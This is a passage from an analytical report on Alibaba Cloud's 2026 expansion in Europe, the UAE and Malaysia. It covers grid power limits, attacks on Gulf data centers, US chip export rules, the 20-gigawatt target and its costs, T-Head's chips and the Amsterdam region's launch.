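Alibaba would be following TikTok, another company with Chinese roots, which announced a €1 billion data center in Finland in 2025. That site is for TikTok's own European data, so it doesn't show that Finnish companies want a Chinese cloud.

### The Netherlands

Amsterdam has one of the largest internet exchanges in the world, where networks connect directly to each other. A provider in the city can therefore reach many European networks without paying an intermediary to carry its data. This is useful for websites, video and games with customers in several countries.

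Electricity is the problem for new data centers because parts of the Dutch grid are full. By 2025, more than 10,000 companies were waiting for a new or larger connection. In 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers for about a year. In 2022, the national government restricted data centers of at least 70 megawatts on sites of more than 10 hectares to a few places in the north.

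A small region in rented halls avoids most of this because the landlord already has a connection. *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud opened in the Netherlands with two data centers. The opening came only five weeks after the company repeated its promise, so it must have had the buildings, the power and most of the equipment by September. Colocation is the most likely explanation, but the September announcement does not confirm it.

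The shortage will matter more if the region does well. A tenant who wants twice the space needs a landlord with twice the power, and competitors want the same halls. Alibaba Cloud may then find it easier to add AI servers in Finland and use Amsterdam mainly as a place to connect to customers. (Dutch and EU security policy could limit the region's growth too.)

### Germany and France

The company already has customers in Germany and France, though it has published little about who they are. The case for expanding in Germany probably rests on manufacturers, many of which have large operations in China. Some already use Alibaba's technology there. BMW, for example, agreed in 2025 to put Qwen in cars for the Chinese market. A carmaker that runs software on Alibaba Cloud in Shanghai could run the same software in Frankfurt without rewriting it.

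But BMW's decision concerned Chinese drivers and rules. In Germany, BMW can choose among American and European providers, and it may prefer to keep its Chinese and European systems separate for security reasons. Alibaba Cloud has not said that German manufacturers prompted its expansion in Frankfurt.

Frankfurt has an internet exchange as important as Amsterdam's and similar difficulty with power. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that a new grid connection took seven to ten years on average in Europe's main data center hubs, which include Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Paris. Alibaba Cloud could not get a new connection within 12 months under those conditions, so it would have to use space that already has power, or a connection that it or a landlord applied for years ago.

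Germany also has a strict energy efficiency law, passed in 2023. Data centers that start operating from July 2026 must bring their total power use down to no more than 1.2 times what the computing equipment draws. If the servers use 10 megawatts, cooling and everything else may add 2 megawatts. Operators must also arrange for at least a tenth of the energy to be reused as heat, a share that rises in later years. Older buildings do not face the same limits yet, which is another reason to rent.

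France has more electricity to spare. Its nuclear plants helped it export a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 10 gigawatts. The government has used this surplus to attract AI projects, and in February 2025 it offered developers 35 sites with faster permits and grid connections. FrenchWeb cites a planned AI campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris, as a sign that such projects now need as much land and power as heavy industry.

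France's electricity surplus does not guarantee power at a particular building in the Paris suburbs, where Alibaba Cloud would have to compete for it. The company may have to build outside the city if it wants a large AI site in France, but it has announced no plan to do so.

The French expansion came only three months after the Paris region opened. The first two zones may have filled up quickly, but it is at least as likely that the company had always planned to equip the site in stages, since it had promised services for AI agents in the second half of the year.

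French customers also have local alternatives. FrenchWeb names the cloud providers OVHcloud and Scaleway, as well as Mistral AI, which develops AI models and is moving into computing infrastructure. FrenchWeb expects Alibaba's offer to appeal most to companies that operate in both Europe and Asia. If that is right, Paris, Frankfurt and Amsterdam will compete for much the same customers.

### The United Arab Emirates

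Relative to its size, the UAE has far larger AI plans than any of the other five countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025) described a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, to begin with a 1-gigawatt data center. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first phase, Stargate UAE, and G42's data center division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026.

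Alibaba is unlikely to have a role in it. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Asia Society, an American policy organization, writes that an earlier deal with Microsoft required G42 to phase out Huawei hardware and sell its stake in ByteDance. Since July 2026, G42 and American companies in the UAE have been able to get advanced AI chips without an export license.

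Yet Alibaba Cloud opened its second Dubai data center in October 2025, five months after the presidents unveiled the campus. The promise to Washington evidently did not stop a Chinese company from selling ordinary cloud services in Dubai. An enlarged site is therefore more likely to serve private companies like ACCUMED, the hospital billing firm, than the state-backed projects Chen had in mind when he spoke of large AI contracts in the Middle East.

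### Attacks on Gulf data centers

Alibaba Cloud announced more capacity in the UAE seven months into a war in which data centers had become targets. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The UAE strikes took two of Amazon's three zones there offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruptions at Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, the ride-hailing service Careem and several other companies.

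Bahrain fared worse, as the whole region went offline when a second zone failed in April. On 15 September, eight days before Li's announcement, Amazon said that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). After the first Bahrain zone failed in March, Amazon had advised customers there to move out of the region, and most did so before the second failed (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

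Separate zones gave less protection than usual. Two of Amazon's three UAE zones went down on the same day, so one of the three pairs a customer could have chosen for its copies failed. Alibaba Cloud had only two zones in Dubai in June 2026, so customers who want copies in two zones there have to use that pair. Only a copy in another country is good protection against a wider attack.

That copy can conflict with rules on data residency. The UAE's central bank, for example, normally requires banks to keep their master records in the country. A bank can respond by using a second provider in the UAE, which would be an opportunity for Alibaba. Huawei's cloud business quickly made this pitch, warning on social media in mid-March against relying on one provider, according to Znews' *Công ty Trung Quốc hưởng lợi từ vùng Vịnh*, which cites an article by the technology publication Rest of World. A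 company not bound by such rules could keep its backup in Europe or in Alibaba's future Turkish region. Istanbul is about 3,000 km from Dubai, so a round trip for data would take at least 30 milliseconds, compared with 48 to Frankfurt. Alibaba Cloud has not presented either site as a safer alternative to the Gulf.

An Alibaba data center in Dubai may be safer than an American one, because a Chinese provider is an unlikely target for Iranian threats. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, and according to the Asia Society, G42 was the only one that was not American. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament again threatened governments and firms that support AI companies he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran.

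If Alibaba Cloud rents space in Dubai, an American company may be renting the next hall, so not knowing the landlord's name matters more there than in Amsterdam. Any site in the city also depends on the local grid and international cables. Fortune (2026) counted 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and reported that fighting threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz.

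Amazon's sites have confirmed losses, but these reports mention no damage to Alibaba's. Alibaba did not answer Rest of World's questions in April about how the war had affected its cloud operations in the region.

The risk to any one building may still be low. The research firm DC Byte counted 233 data centers in the Gulf, and only a handful had been affected by mid-March, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The three Amazon sites hit on 1 March are 1.3% of the total. But that count covers less than three weeks of war, and a 1.3% chance of losing a building is high for a bank that plans for a few hours of downtime a year.

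Construction in the Gulf has mostly continued. EnterpriseAM found no broad work stoppages, although insurance costs had risen sharply and some foreign developers' boards had become more cautious about new commitments. The Straits Times reports that officials are considering whether to spread the later phases of the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites and put some of it underground. Such protection is expensive, and a company that rents a hall in Dubai can do little of it alone. Alibaba Cloud can more easily limit its losses by keeping its site small. It has promised to expand in the UAE but has given no figure, so a small site would still fit that promise.

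## The 20-gigawatt target, its cost and its chips

The new regions are part of a much larger plan. On 22 September 2026, the day before Li named the countries, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. Eight weeks later, after the United States tightened its chip rules, Wu said that Alibaba might lower the target and reduce its capital spending somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He gave no new figure.

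Data center capacity in gigawatts is the electric power the centers can draw. How much computing they do depends on the chips inside. Wu's Chinese wording refers to data centers that Alibaba Cloud "operates", and he said the company would expand with partners (澎湃新闻, *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型*, 2026). Rented halls would therefore count toward the target, and Alibaba would not have to pay for all the buildings itself.

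### The size of the target

Wu had announced a similar goal a year earlier, at the September 2025 conference, where he said that the "scale of energy consumption" of Alibaba Cloud's data centers would grow tenfold from 2022 to 2032. If that phrase refers to capacity, the 20-gigawatt target restates the earlier goal, and the company had about 2 gigawatts in 2022.

Energy use and capacity may not grow at the same rate, because energy use also depends on how hard the machines work. If the data centers drew half of their maximum power on average in 2022 and draw 70% in 2032, a tenfold rise in energy use would require only about a sevenfold rise in capacity, from 2.8 gigawatts in 2022. Alibaba has not published its capacity for either 2022 or 2026, so nobody outside the company can tell whether capacity would also grow tenfold.

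To grow from 2 to 20 gigawatts in ten years, Alibaba Cloud has to expand by 26% a year. At a steady rate, it would have had about 4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have about 5 now. China had about 20 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025, out of 82 worldwide, according to McKinsey figures in The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?*. Four gigawatts would be a fifth of the national total, which seems high but not impossible for China's largest cloud provider. If the estimate of 5 gigawatts now is right, the company still has to add 15 gigawatts in six years, or 2.5 a year.

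At full load for a whole year, the target would mean

20 GW × 8,760 hours = about 175 terawatt-hours,

which is roughly twice Finland's electricity consumption. Data centers rarely run at full load, and at 60% the figure would be 105 terawatt-hours. Even so, the target would not make Alibaba the largest provider. Microsoft already operates about 12 gigawatts and plans to reach 38 by 2032, according to a Bloomberg report that The Daily Upside cites.

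Europe's share of the 20 gigawatts is unknown, but most of the capacity will almost certainly be in China. Even if only a tenth were in Europe and the Middle East, that would be 2 gigawatts, or nearly 30 sites of 70 megawatts, the size at which the Dutch restrictions begin. Two rented data centers in the Netherlands will provide very little of that capacity.

### What a gigawatt costs and earns

In February 2025, Alibaba announced a plan to invest $53 billion over three years, more than it had spent on cloud and AI infrastructure in the previous ten years. But that money would pay for far less than 20 gigawatts.

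The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the average construction cost of a data center in the United States at $11.7 million per megawatt in 2025, or $11.7 billion per gigawatt, excluding servers. At that price, the plan's entire budget would cover 4.5 gigawatts of data centers without servers. The servers cost far more. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion in all, about $35 billion of which goes to Nvidia. By his estimate, the budget would cover about one gigawatt.

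At American prices, the buildings alone for 20 gigawatts would cost $234 billion. Building in China is cheaper, and a gigawatt of ordinary cloud servers costs much less than a gigawatt of AI chips, but the three-year plan can still only pay for the first part of the target.

Citigroup estimates that the target could support more than $160 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by fiscal 2033, Global Times reported, which comes to about $8 billion per gigawatt. The Tencent News article *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. These two figures are hard to reconcile with Huang's. A gigawatt would bring in $24 billion over three years, so it could cost no more than that, even if it cost nothing to run. At $50 billion, it would take more than six years to pay for itself, and many of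 the chips would be obsolete by then.

Part of the gap arises because Citigroup counts only outside customers, while some of the capacity will serve Alibaba's own shops and AI laboratories. A lower cost per gigawatt would have to account for the rest, which is one reason Alibaba's own chips matter so much to the plan.

To reach Citigroup's figure of $160 billion, revenue from outside customers would also have to grow about 34% a year for six years. Those customers brought in about 47 billion yuan ($7 billion) in the September quarter, according to the German stock market article *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), or $28 billion at a yearly rate. Alibaba's own goal requires similar growth over the years it covers. The company is aiming for $100 billion from outside customers in fiscal 2031, with a profit margin above 20%, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. Wu kept that goal in November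 even as he cast doubt on the 20 gigawatts, so he must either expect to earn more from each gigawatt or never have needed all 20 to reach it.

### How Alibaba pays for it

Cloud revenue doesn't yet cover the spending, but it is growing fast enough to make the spending look reasonable. Revenue rose 45% to 48.4 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, from 33.4 billion a year earlier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025), and the September quarter was better still.

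| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Of which AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud profit (adjusted, before interest, tax and amortization) | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.8 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Alibaba Group's free cash flow, roughly the cash it brings in minus its capital spending, was about negative 79 billion yuan ($11.8 billion) over the two quarters. The company attributes the decline from a year earlier mainly to spending on cloud infrastructure. Customers' prepayments for cloud services and smaller losses in fast delivery offset part of the decline.

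The group's capital spending in those six months came to 118 billion yuan, nearly a third of the three-year budget. It had spent about 120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, according to am730's *阿里巴巴上季經調整盈利103.52億人幣 按年跌逾7成*. The pace has therefore about doubled, but not all of the increase buys more capacity. 饶 reports that the company also attributes the increase to higher chip component prices and purchases of ordinary processors for AI agents.

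At the pace of those two quarters, Alibaba would spend about $35 billion a year, or $212 billion in six years. It may still have to add 15 gigawatts, which would leave $14 billion per gigawatt. At American prices, that would cover the buildings but very few of the servers. To reach the original target, the company would have needed much higher spending, much cheaper servers or partners willing to pay for most of the buildings.

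Wu expects the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow only in the second half of 2028, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). At the last quarter's rate, Alibaba would use up 241 billion yuan ($36 billion) in seven quarters. It held $72.8 billion in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, but only $32.9 billion after debt, according to *Alibaba-Aktie*. Alibaba can afford this spending but will probably want outside money as well.

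In August 2026 Alibaba raised about HK$80 billion ($10 billion) for AI infrastructure by selling new shares. In November its chip designer, T-Head, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, which could raise more. Selling shares is an expensive way to raise money now, because Alibaba's share price fell by about 43% between the start of the year and the November results.

Investors disagree about how serious this is. The brokerage Mizuho thinks the new American rules will delay cloud growth without changing the case for investing in the company, and that scarce computing power could support prices, 凤凰网 reports. In November 2025, Wu was still planning "aggressive" investment and saw little danger of an AI bubble in the next three years, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. A year later he was still confident in demand, but he expects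 cloud revenue to grow by only 30% to 45% in the next fiscal year because he is unsure of getting enough chips.

### What US rules allow outside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Department of Commerce, regulates advanced AI chips made with American technology, wherever they are. Its rules depend on both who uses a chip and where it goes. A supplier needs a license to deliver advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms. Alibaba therefore cannot install Nvidia's best chips in its data centers in Frankfurt, Paris or Dubai without a license, and the same restriction applies to its data centers in Hangzhou.

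In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy for somewhat older chips and began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar models case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). But the policy applies to users located in China, so it does not help a site in Frankfurt. It may now have little effect even in China. Nvidia said in November that it no longer ships Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*.

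A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips used to be able to rent time on them in another company's data center, for example in Malaysia. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology.

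A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely closes that route. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere outside the United States, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this measure is twice the peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions a second, times the number of bits in each operation. One Nvidia H100 has 15,832 units, so

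12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

reach the limit. With the newer B200, 334 chips exceed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 758 older chips fill 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt at 10 kilowatts each. What a Chinese company can rent from a data center without triggering the new rule is therefore about a twenty-thousandth of Alibaba's target.

Splitting the chips over several buildings doesn't avoid the limit if the buildings are networked to work as one, because the rule adds the chips together. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that indirect access through an intermediary counts too. If a European company bought Nvidia servers and let Alibaba Cloud sell time on them under its own name, the European company's supplier would need a license once the volume passed the limit. Data centers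 that already provided more than the limit before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

A second test applies to data centers below the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now says its older rule already covered data centers where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. Nvidia seems to take this seriously. In November, it told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

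Parts of the rule may not survive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable", and WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027. But a European landlord or an Nvidia dealer has little to gain from testing the law on Alibaba's behalf, so the rule can work even if its legal basis is weak.

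BIS may grant licenses case by case. It has not explained which factors it will consider, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The UAE's easier access to American chips does little for Alibaba's Dubai site, because the restrictions on Chinese users also apply there.

Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which would suit Trendyol or Alibaba's other shops, but the exemption does not cover Qwen.

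These rules concern advanced AI chips, so Alibaba Cloud can still open regions in Finland and Turkey with ordinary servers and sell website hosting, databases and company software. Those products still bring in most of its revenue. The bank JPMorgan estimates that AI sales outside China are less than 10% of Alibaba's cloud revenue and expects the direct loss to be small, according to The Business Times. That is more reassuring for the next year or two than for the long run, because Alibaba wants to build its business abroad on AI.

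Under the rules, a German company may download Alibaba's Qwen model and run it on Nvidia chips at a German provider without a license, but Alibaba Cloud cannot install the same chips in Frankfurt to offer Qwen.

### The Zhenwu V900

Alibaba designs its own chips through T-Head. On the day Wu set the 20-gigawatt target, T-Head presented the Zhenwu V900, an AI chip for training and running models. Wu called it the most powerful in China. According to The Business Times, it has three times the performance of T-Head's M890, which came out in May 2026, and up to 500,000 V900s can work together in one cluster. Mass production and sales are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

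"Three times the performance" is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Chinese companies have used the M890 as a substitute for Nvidia's H200, according to The Daily Upside. If the two were equal, tripling the H200's score on the American measure would give about 47,500, between Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 and B300 at 54,000. That estimate is probably too high, since a substitute can be slower than the original. Nvidia will also have newer chips by then, as it has released two generations since the H200 and was about to release a third.

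Raw chip speed matters less for Alibaba because it also designs the servers and the models. It can tune Qwen to its own chips, and it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Neil Shah, of the market research firm Counterpoint, praised this integrated design but warned that independence from foreign suppliers could slow the company down. According to FrenchWeb, the design also has a drawback for customers, who become more dependent on a supplier that controls the chips, the data centers and the models.

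The November results support Shah's warning. Although demand exceeded supply, Wu had to forecast slower growth because Alibaba cannot get the American chips and does not yet have enough of its own. 凤凰网 describes the period until 2027 and 2028 as a supply gap.

### Can Alibaba make enough of them?

T-Head designs chips but has no factory. The best factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, but the November rule makes it harder for foreign manufacturers to produce advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. In practice, this leaves T-Head with factories in mainland China, above all SMIC's. American and Dutch export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips. SMIC can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and yields fewer good chips from each wafer. Huawei and other Chinese designers compete for the same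 production. Fast memory is also scarce because the United States restricts its export to China.

If half of the 15 gigawatts still to come were for AI, Alibaba would need roughly 3.75 million V900 chips, or more than 600,000 a year for six years, in addition to any it sold to others. This assumes that each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a full cluster of 500,000 chips would draw one gigawatt.

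Alibaba has already started to rely on its own chips. Wu said that Qwen's next generation is training on them and that Model Studio runs models on domestic chips, according to HK01. He expects large-scale production of the V900 in 2027 and 2028. 财新网's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing after 2027 to come from T-Head and will invest heavily in expanding production. Money can help secure factory space and memory, but it can't buy the missing machines. Francis Fong, a technology analyst in Hong Kong, similarly writes in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that in-house chips are no "silver bullet" because production, packaging and software all remain difficult.

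### Can it use them in Europe?

Wu expects computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, when the Finnish and Turkish regions are due to open and expand. Each V900 sent to Helsinki is one fewer for Qwen or for customers in Shanghai. Unless European customers pay noticeably more, Alibaba has good reason to serve China first.

American law may also apply to the V900. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world could violate its rules, because the makers had probably used American software or equipment without permission. It gave only Huawei's Ascend chips as examples, but the same reasoning would apply to the V900. BIS kept the underlying rule on foreign-made chips when it rewrote the others in November, and a controlled chip stays controlled after it is built into a server, according to National Law Review.

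Alibaba might accept that risk, but a Dutch landlord, a European reseller or a bank with business in the United States might not. Alibaba Cloud depends on such partners when it rents space. It is unclear whether BIS would act against a few racks of V900s in Amsterdam.

If V900s reach Europe, Alibaba Cloud will find it easier to use them to sell Qwen than to rent them to European AI developers. Most AI developers write code for Nvidia's programming tools, so companies renting V900s would have to adapt their code and may not want to. Companies that buy Qwen's output by the token don't have to write code for the chip.

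## The Amsterdam opening and the remaining sites, October to December 2026

Alibaba Cloud opened its Dutch region on 29 October 2026 with two data centers in Amsterdam, where it was holding its first International Apsara Conference. Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that day that customers could immediately rent servers, storage and networks, and use databases, security products and tools for analyzing large data sets. The company also planned to offer services for AI agents but gave no date for them.

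Most of the planned services are meant to control agents. An agent may write a program and then run it, so a mistake, or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, can do serious damage. ACS Agent Sandbox uses the server's hardware to isolate an agent from everything else on the machine. Other products monitor security risks or help staff run the systems. When the Paris region opened in June, Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised such services for European markets in the second half of the year, but Amsterdam opened four months into that period without any of them. The June list also included AgentRun, a platform for developing agents, which is missing from the Amsterdam list.

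### Owner, power and models

Alibaba Cloud did not name the owner of the Amsterdam buildings or disclose their electric power. Yuan Zhiming, a vice president of the international business, told reporters in Hong Kong on 17 November that Alibaba mostly rents its computing capacity abroad, while in China it mostly builds its own, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026). Given this and the five weeks between promise and opening, Alibaba Cloud is very likely using colocation in Amsterdam. The Stack could not tell in June whether Alibaba owned the Paris site, and renting is now the better guess there too.

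"Rented" can mean a hall for Alibaba's own servers or time on someone else's servers. Alibaba has apparently done both abroad. It rents three data centers in Hong Kong, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026). In Southeast Asia, its Singapore subsidiary Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and others for computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba's AI Boom Meets NVIDIA Scandal* (2026), which repeats a claim Reuters attributed to an anonymous source.

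In November the US Commerce Department put Apex and six companies linked to Megaspeed on its Entity List, citing a significant risk that the companies could be involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. Suppliers now need a license to send them goods covered by American export rules, and the department will normally refuse to grant one. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The listing doesn't cover Alibaba Cloud's European sites, but it may make European landlords and suppliers more careful.

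Yuan said Alibaba's cloud can use chips from Nvidia, T-Head or other makers, so it is unclear which chips are in Amsterdam. T-Head's chips are already in use outside mainland China, but his examples were all in Hong Kong and Macau, where banks, government bodies and telecom operators train and run models on them.

It is also unclear which Qwen models, if any, run in Amsterdam. When Model Studio became available in Japan in June, Alibaba Cloud named Qwen3.7-Plus as the model customers could use there, but it named none for the Netherlands. One Dutch partner, orq.ai, offers Qwen through Model Studio and promises to keep data in the EU, but a model running in Frankfurt would also meet that promise. A developer who rents a server in Amsterdam may therefore have to send every Qwen request to another country. If that country is Germany, the delay is trivial, but a customer whose contract requires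 processing in the Netherlands could not use the service.

### The September promises on 6 December

About ten weeks after the September announcement, Alibaba Cloud had opened new data centers in two of the eight places, the Netherlands and Malaysia. The Malaysian data center, its third in Johor and sixth in the country, opened in November, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии*. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) dates the opening to 19 November, but it also wrongly describes Alibaba as the owner of TikTok, so the month is more certain than the day.

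| Place | Promise of September 2026 | Status on 6 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | First region | Open since 29 October, two data centers | Alibaba Cloud |
| Finland | First region | Planned for 2027 | ServerNews |
| Turkey | First region | Planned for 2027 | ServerNews |
| Germany | Expansion | Planned, no opening announced | etnet |
| France | Expansion | Planned, no opening announced | etnet |
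| United Arab Emirates | Expansion | Planned, no opening announced | etnet |
| Malaysia | Expansion | Third Johor data center opened in November | ServerNews |
| Hong Kong | Expansion | Planned as the top priority, no opening announced | HK01 |

The day after the Amsterdam opening, Woollacott wrote on the technology site ITPro that Alibaba Cloud had "recently launched its first cloud regions in Türkiye and Finland", which contradicts this table. The claim was almost certainly a mistake, since the company's release listed Finland as planned and called Amsterdam its fourth European region, after Frankfurt, London and Paris.

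The company's count of regions leaves no room for the other two either. Without Nanjing and Fuzhou, the Alibaba Cloud list from the summer has 14 regions in China (including Hong Kong), eight elsewhere in East and Southeast Asia, two in the United States, and one each in Mexico, Frankfurt, London, Paris, Dubai and Riyadh. Brazil and Amsterdam opened later, so the sum is

14 + 8 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 32 regions,

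which is exactly the total that the company gave on 29 October, along with 109 zones. Finland and Turkey would have made it 34.

Woollacott's September article for ITPro, *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out* (2026), had correctly described the same regions as still being created. The most likely explanation for the later error is that the old plan was put in the past tense by mistake. The plans in the Dutch release don't include Turkey, but they covered only "key European markets". After the Amsterdam opening, ServerNews still reported that the Turkish region was planned, and Yuan included it in his list on 17 November.

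The deadline has become less clear, though. In September, "the next 12 months" meant by September 2027. Alibaba Cloud used the same phrase in late October, and Yuan used it in mid-November, which would give the company until November 2027. He may have been repeating the September plan, since his list included the Netherlands, where a data center had already opened. But the list also included Brazil, which was not in that plan, so the company may intend to add more data centers in both the Netherlands and Brazil.

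Yuan said Hong Kong would get its new capacity faster than the other places, because demand there exceeds what the three rented data centers can supply. He reported no such shortage in Europe. If servers or chips run short, Helsinki and Istanbul will probably wait longer than Hong Kong.

### Apsara Stack

At the Amsterdam conference, Alibaba Cloud also presented a new version of Apsara Stack, which lets customers run its public cloud software in their own data centers. The package includes more than 80 cloud and AI products. ServerNews reports that Alibaba first offered Apsara Stack outside China in 2018.

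For example, a hospital group that buys it puts racks of servers in its own building, and the software combines them into a private cloud. When a department needs a database, it orders one on an internal web page, and the software finds room for it on the servers. If the group also rents servers in Amsterdam for its public website, it can manage both with the same tools. This combination of private and public cloud is called a hybrid cloud.

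Apsara Stack may suit buyers who would never put their data in a foreign public cloud. FrenchWeb suggests that customers choosing a cloud ask who administers the machines, where data needed for support goes, who holds the encryption keys, which subcontractors are involved, and how easily they can move elsewhere. In a public region, many of the answers depend on Alibaba Cloud. With Apsara Stack, the hospital group could have its own staff run the machines and keep the keys and patient records in the building.

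The hospital would still depend on Alibaba for the software. Its staff could not fully inspect the software, and they would need updates from Alibaba and probably help from its engineers when something serious broke. A careful buyer would ask whether the round-the-clock support requires a remote connection. If sanctions or a dispute stopped the updates, the system would keep working for a while, but new security holes would stay open. The more of the 80 products the hospital used, the harder it would be to leave Alibaba.

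In June, The Next Web (2026) described Europe as rapidly reassessing its dependence on foreign cloud providers. Apsara Stack may be acceptable to a company that mainly objects to someone else running its machines, but it won't be to a ministry that objects to relying on a Chinese supplier at all.

In Turkey, Apsara Stack may fit the rules better than the planned public region. Public bodies there may keep cloud data on their own systems, and banks may use hardware reserved for them. Apsara Stack could also reduce the chip problem in Europe. The American restriction on Chinese buyers would not normally apply to a Finnish hospital that buys Nvidia servers for its own use, even if the software came from Alibaba, because the hospital is not headquartered in China.

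The customer loses some flexibility because a private cloud needs enough machines for the busiest hour. If the peak is three times the average load, two thirds of the capacity is idle on average. On a public cloud, the customer can rent the extra servers only when it needs them.

Alibaba Cloud said the new version had improved "operational accuracy" to 92.5% and automation to 70%, but it did not explain how it measured either, so the figures can't be used to compare Apsara Stack with its rivals. Among those rivals, Amazon's Outposts puts Amazon's own racks in a customer's building, and Google sells a version of its cloud that works without any connection to Google. A company with enough skilled staff can also use OpenStack, which is free, open-source software for building a private cloud.

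### What the Amsterdam customers have committed to

Li called the new region "a direct response to the strong demand we see from local businesses", and the company named five businesses as evidence.

| Company | Business | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | Programming tools | Exploring the use of Qwen in Junie, its coding assistant |
| orq.ai | Platform for using language models | Partnership to offer Qwen to its customers |
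| Monks | Marketing and technology services | Adding Alibaba's models to its marketing platform |
| Magnific | AI tools for creative work | Has added Alibaba's models to its platform |
| Idea.ai | Design marketplace | Already generates images and other media with Alibaba's models |

All five customers are interested in Alibaba's models. In the release, none of them said it would rent servers in Amsterdam or move a database there, though those were the services available on the first day. This is some evidence of demand for Qwen but very little evidence of demand for the Dutch data centers.

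These commitments are also easy to reverse. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code and testing the results. The head of AI at Monks praised the "optionality" the deal gives its clients, which suggests that Monks wants to be able to switch. JetBrains is considering Qwen both in the cloud and on developers' own computers, where Alibaba would earn nothing from the computing.

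ACCUMED, a hospital billing company, made a firmer commitment when it moved core systems to Alibaba Cloud in Dubai, because it can't replace such systems quickly.

### Market shares and prices

Alibaba is a very small provider in Europe. Synergy estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market. European providers had 15%, and the largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. That leaves about 15% for everyone else, including Oracle, IBM and Alibaba. Synergy puts Alibaba's worldwide share at only about 4%, and most of its business is in China, so its share in Europe is probably well below 4%.

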